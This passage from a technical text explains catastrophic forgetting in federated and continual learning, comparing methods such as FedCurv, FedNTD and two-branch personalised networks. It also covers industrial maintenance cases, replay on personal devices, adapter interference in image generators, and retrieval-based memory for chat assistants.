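In the one-weight example, take λ = 0.5 and let both clients train to convergence. After the first round, A reports 0 and B reports 1. A's penalty is then 0.5(w − 1)², which equals B's loss, and B's penalty is 2w², which equals A's loss. Both clients now minimise the sum of the two losses and converge to w = 0.2.

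In the third round, the penalties no longer equal the other client's loss, because they are centred on 0.2, which is neither client's own best value. After many rounds the average settles at 0.14, with an average loss of 0.204, still far better than 0.31. Shoham and colleagues justify the penalty by assuming that long local training brings each client close to its own optimum, but the penalty itself keeps clients away from it.

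A client doesn't need to see other clients' weights. Multiplying out the squares leaves only two sums over clients, one of F_j,i and one of F_j,i × w_j,i. The server computes both sums, and each client subtracts its own part. The traffic per client therefore doesn't grow with the number of clients, but each client sends three lists of numbers per round instead of one.

Shoham and colleagues tested FedCurv on images of handwritten digits spread over 96 simulated devices, most of which held images of only one or two different digits. They compared it with federated averaging and with FedProx, which adds a plain distance penalty to each client's loss. The table gives the number of rounds each method took to reach a given accuracy.

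| Passes through local data per round | Method | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Federated averaging | 22 | 30 | 76 |
| 50 | FedProx | 16 | 22 | 140 |
| 50 | FedCurv | 6 | 9 | 38 |
| 10 | Federated averaging | 43 | 51 | 106 |
| 10 | FedProx | 33 | 46 | 115 |
| 10 | FedCurv | 27 | 35 | 99 |

With 50 passes, FedCurv reached 90% in nine rounds, less than a third of the number federated averaging needed. But FedCurv uploads three lists the size of the model each round, so it reduced traffic only slightly, from 30 uploads to 27. To reach 95%, FedCurv needed 114 uploads and federated averaging needed 76. Shoham and colleagues suggest sending only the most important entries, but they had not tried it.

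The advantage also didn't carry over well to other tests. Lee and colleagues compared the methods in 14 settings, using four image datasets and several ways of dividing them, and FedCurv did worse than plain federated averaging in 11.

### Distilling the wrong answers

Lee and colleagues' own method, FedNTD, uses distillation instead. The teacher is the shared model that the client has just downloaded, so the client needs no additional data or traffic. FedNTD leaves the correct class out of the distillation, because holding that class's probability near the shared model's value, as ordinary distillation does, would interfere with what the client has to learn.

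Suppose the shared model gives a picture of a cat the probabilities cat 0.5, dog 0.3, ship 0.15 and truck 0.05. Without the cat, the others rescale to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The client rescales its own probabilities in the same way and minimises

L_new + β × KL(shared model's rescaled probabilities ‖ its own)

The client's model can become arbitrarily confident that a picture shows a cat, as long as its relative scores for the other classes, such as dog, ship and truck, stay the same. Each cat picture therefore helps preserve what the network knows about the other classes, and classes that are rarer on the client get more protection. If there are C classes and a class makes up a share p of the client's data, its weight in the retention term is (1 − p)/(C − 1). With ten classes and a client that has only cat pictures, the weight is zero for cats and one ninth for each of the other nine classes.

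Here are the results on CIFAR-10, where a lower split parameter means more uneven clients.

| Method | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 28.2% | 46.5% | 57.2% | 62.5% |
| FedCurv | 33.6% | 44.3% | 54.9% | 59.4% |
| FedProx | 37.2% | 47.7% | 57.4% | 62.4% |
| SCAFFOLD | 10.0% | 23.1% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| FedNTD | 40.2% | 54.4% | 62.4% | 66.1% |

SCAFFOLD estimates how far each client drifts and corrects its updates, but this requires sending about twice as much data. It works well when clients' data differ moderately and fails when they differ greatly. FedNTD beat federated averaging in all 14 settings. Its local copies also did about as well on their own clients' classes as ordinary copies did, so much of the loss on other classes was avoidable.

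Averaging also works better if the copies stay internally similar. Lee and colleagues labelled each unit in a layer by the class that activates it most on average, then checked how many units kept their label from one shared model to the next. In the larger of the two layers they examined, with the most uneven data split, 67% of units kept their label under federated averaging and 86% under FedNTD.

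They also report that accuracy rises as forgetting falls, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Their forgetting score is the average drop from each class's peak accuracy to its final accuracy. Since CIFAR-10's test set has equally many pictures of every class, final accuracy plus forgetting must equal the average peak. With a split parameter of 0.1, that peak is about 97% for federated averaging and 96% for FedNTD, so one figure nearly determines the other. A network that answers "cat" to almost everything scores close to 100% on cats in that round, so the high peaks probably don't mean that the network could ever tell all ten classes apart.

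### Leaving the missing classes alone

Legate and colleagues trace much of the forgetting to the classification loss. If z_c is the network's score for class c and y is the correct class, the ordinary loss is

−z_y + log(the sum, over all classes c, of exp(z_c))

Lowering the second term pushes down the score of every wrong class at every step, including classes the client doesn't have. Nothing pushes the scores of those missing classes back up, as with words that a new text never uses. Legate and colleagues multiply each exp(z_c) by β_c, the class's share of the client's data. Suppose a client has only cats and dogs, in equal numbers, and the scores of cats, dogs and ships are equal. An ordinary step on a cat then pushes down the ship score with a gradient of one third. Weighting the classes by their shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 makes that gradient zero.

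The experiments used 100 clients with very uneven data and the best learning rate for each method. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.0% to 58.1% on CIFAR-100, and changed little on handwritten characters (85.3% and 84.8%). The method was also more robust to high learning rates and to more local steps per round, so clients can upload less often. It helped most when few clients took part in each round, probably because the model isn't being trained on the absent clients' data and can forget it.

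The change has a drawback for anyone who wants a personal copy. In the round that Legate and colleagues examined closely, ordinary copies did much better on their own client's data than on other clients' data, while copies trained with the new loss had no such advantage. That is ideal for a shared model, but a phone owner who only needs to recognize cats and dogs would rather have a copy that no longer predicts ships.

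### When the download erases local learning

Federated training can also destroy what a client has learned, because the new shared weights replace the client's tuned copy at the start of each round. Pang, Ni and Zhong, in *Decoupling Shared and Personalized Knowledge* (2026), tracked this on a client whose data was only quick line drawings. Its accuracy dropped at each download and recovered during local training.

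The simplest remedy is to keep a personal copy aside, as Ditto does, but then only a penalty connects the copy to the shared model. Pang and colleagues build both into one network. It has two sets of lower layers that read the same picture, one shared and one private. The network adds their outputs,

z = f(x; shared weights) + f(x; private weights)

and passes z to private upper layers that produce the answer. Only the shared branch travels to the server, so no download can overwrite the rest.

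Each client first trains an ordinary network on only its own data for 150 rounds. It then copies the lower layers to form the two branches and joins federated training for another 150 rounds. By then the private branch already handles much of the client's data. When the network gets an example right, the error is small and there is little change to the shared branch, which therefore learns mainly what the private branch has missed. Without the initial local training, average accuracy was about two points lower on both datasets where Pang and colleagues tested this.

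Each client in the tests has only 100 to 1,000 labelled images, all from one source, such as a hospital collection or a drawing style. The table gives average accuracy across clients. FedBN is an earlier method that keeps only the normalisation layers private.

| Data | Each client alone | Federated averaging | FedBN | Two branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 4 clients | 80.7% | 79.6% | 81.0% | 83.4% |
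| Digits, 5 clients | 82.6% | 82.7% | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Office objects, 4 clients | 65.1% | 62.7% | 70.5% | 73.4% |
| Objects in six styles, 6 clients | 42.8% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 50.3% |

One shared model, trained by federated averaging, did better than separate models for 8 of the 19 clients. The client with line drawings scored 73.1% with its own model and 56.1% with the shared one. The two-branch network beat separate models for all 19 clients, though another method did better still for some of them.

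Part of the gain may come from the larger number of weights each client stores. The best results came from sharing about 70% of the network, and each client keeps two copies of those layers, so it stores about 1.7 times as many weights as the networks in the comparison. Each client uploads 30% to 37% less per round. Like other methods that keep part of the model private, this one suits hospitals better than phones.

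A client that joins late can reuse the shared branch. Pang and colleagues left one image source out of training and then added it as a new client. Freezing the shared branch and training only the private parts gave the best starting accuracy and the fastest learning. Fine-tuning the whole model was slower because the first updates damaged the shared branch. In ordinary local adaptation, training the output layer first prevents the same damage.

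### Factories, where both problems meet

In federated continual learning, clients' data keeps changing while they train together, so the shared model can forget what it learned from other clients and from earlier data. *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (2026) studies a small industrial case in which a few sites have jointly trained a classifier on welding cycles. The classifier identifies the condition of the tool and the surface from 252 measurements per cycle. The sites' data covers six classes, all with new or worn tools. Another site then joins with data that also includes damaged tools, which adds three classes.

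The joining site has 24 records of each new class and only 6 of each old one. It must learn the new classes without the other sites' data and still recognize the old ones, since its own tools will be new or worn most of the time. The method adapts locally and stores three vectors of 150 numbers for each old class. Together, the 18 vectors hold about as much data as eleven raw records. For each old class, a small network learns to reconstruct typical records, which helps the site detect cycles that belong to none of the old classes.

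If each site or product had its own model, no model could overwrite what another had learned. But each would have to learn from its own few records, and a new product would start with none. A single shared model can apply what products have in common to new ones, but it has to be kept from forgetting.

Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, took the single-model approach at Bosch to predict when high-volume precision machines need maintenance. Factories often can't store old records for retraining, because there are too many or because of rules on keeping data. The researchers' method, ReCL, recovers approximate training examples from the network's own weights and mixes them with the new data.

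The two-weight model shows why this can work. Its weights started at (0, 0), and training on the single input (1, 0) moved them to (1, 0). Each gradient step is a multiple of the input, so the final weights point in the direction of the training example. In a classifier, long training tends towards weights that separate the classes by the widest possible margin, and the examples nearest the boundary largely determine those weights. ReCL searches for inputs that would explain the trained weights.

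Janetzky and colleagues report that adding ReCL to existing methods produced large gains on public image datasets, a public industrial dataset and Bosch's machine data. ReCL needs no stored records, but it suggests that deleting records doesn't always delete what they contained. A company that bars keeping customer data would have to ask whether a model complies if someone can reconstruct that data from it.

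### One owner, changing data

The same conflict arises within one person's copy of a model when that person's life changes. Suppose a head-worn camera uses a model to recognise what its owner is doing, and the model is trained on each day's video. The example tracks the model's loss on cooking, which the owner does on Monday and not again until Sunday.

| Moment | Loss on cooking |
|---|---|
| Shared model, never adapted | 1.1 |
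| Personal copy, just after Monday's training | 0.5 |
| Personal copy on Sunday, before any new training | 1.4 |

By the time its owner cooks again on Sunday, the copy's loss on cooking has risen by 0.9, to 1.4. Forgetting measured at re-exposure, when an old activity returns, includes only what affects the owner, so activities that never return are left out. If the loss had risen only to 0.9, the copy would still have forgotten something, but it would have served its owner better than the shared model. At 1.4 it does worse, so the device should have gone back to the shared model for cooking.

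Replay is easier here than in federated training. The old data belongs to the same person, so the device can keep it without exposing anyone else, and the only limit is space. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots, how well replay works depends on how representative the stored data is. If the camera stored only last week's video, replay would not protect what the model learned from its owner's activities in the spring.

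Image generators raise the same problem when someone teaches one to draw several personal subjects in turn. A person might train it on a few photographs of their dog and later on a few of their teapot. The second round of training can spoil the drawings of the dog. A separate LoRA adapter for each subject avoids this as long as every picture contains only one of them. For the dog beside the teapot, the generator needs both adapters, and its weight matrix becomes

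W + A₁B₁ + A₂B₂

Ignoring scale factors, if x is the internal representation of the dog, the teapot's adapter adds A₂B₂x to the result. The dog stays the same only if that term is zero, so the two subjects can interfere even though neither adapter changed after its own training.

The survey also cautions that ten good copies of a model, each adapted to a separate task, don't show that any system can accumulate skills. Showing that requires an accuracy matrix for a single system. The survey cites a test on ten long simulated robot tasks in which low-rank adapters reached a higher peak success on new tasks than full fine-tuning and left the earlier tasks' parameters untouched.

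### Memory outside the weights

A chat assistant can adapt to its user without training. It stores facts in a file or database, for example that the user lives in Ohio and is allergic to nuts. When the user asks a question, software searches the store and adds the relevant entries to the prompt. The weights stay the same for everybody, so storing facts about one user can't erase general knowledge or weaken refusals the way fine-tuning can. Deleting an entry removes it from the store completely, which is hard to do once a fact is in the weights.

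Such a memory also works well for plain facts. In the self-distillation experiments, giving the model the right article beat every kind of training, though a real search won't always find the right one. A memory works less well for habits and taste. In Sui and colleagues' comparison, a private adapter beat a prompt containing the user's history on three tasks out of four.

Forgetting can still happen when the assistant retrieves facts from the store. Suppose the user moves from Ohio to Texas and the assistant stores the new address without removing the old one. A search may then return either address or both. If a user with thousands of entries asks about nuts, the search may return ten recipes and leave the user's allergy out of the prompt. The allergy is still in the store, much as knowledge can remain in a network's weights but be out of reach. The store is much easier to repair, though,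 because a person can read and correct its entries. *Physical AI* lists searching, choosing the right module and maintaining the store as ongoing overhead.

*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) treats this as incremental learning in its own right. The harness is everything around a fixed model that prepares its input and carries out its actions, including the memory and the tools it can call. Updating the harness can break behaviour that used to work. For example, an instruction that fixes one tool call may break another. The paper therefore defines retention in terms of behaviour, so that a correct answer or a successful series of actions must still succeed after later updates, given the same input and conditions.

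In its procedure, one component proposes a changed harness and keeps it separate from the running system. Another accepts the change only if it improves the current task, earlier successes still hold and the result is valid. Gradient Episodic Memory imposes much the same condition on weight updates, but uses gradients to predict whether an update will harm performance on earlier tasks. The harness procedure can rerun the old cases instead, which takes longer as they accumulate.

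### Which goal applies

How much a model can forget depends mostly on who will use it. A network with a shared and a private branch must both adapt and remember. The private branch can forget whatever its client doesn't need, but the shared branch must keep working for every hospital that downloads it.

Keeping the original model helps only if someone notices what the adapted copy has forgotten, so the camera must keep comparing its copy with the shared model. If storage allows only one set of weights, or each update overwrites the last, the developer can't restore the original and needs stronger protection against forgetting during training.

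It is hardest to judge which old inputs will return. The best guide is the record of past inputs, if it goes back far enough. If a keyboard's owner wrote 5% of last year's messages in Spanish, its test data should include Spanish, even if the owner wrote none last week. A rare class needs more care than its share suggests when mistakes on it have serious consequences. Damaged tools may appear only occasionally at the welding site, but detecting them is probably the main reason for having a classifier there.
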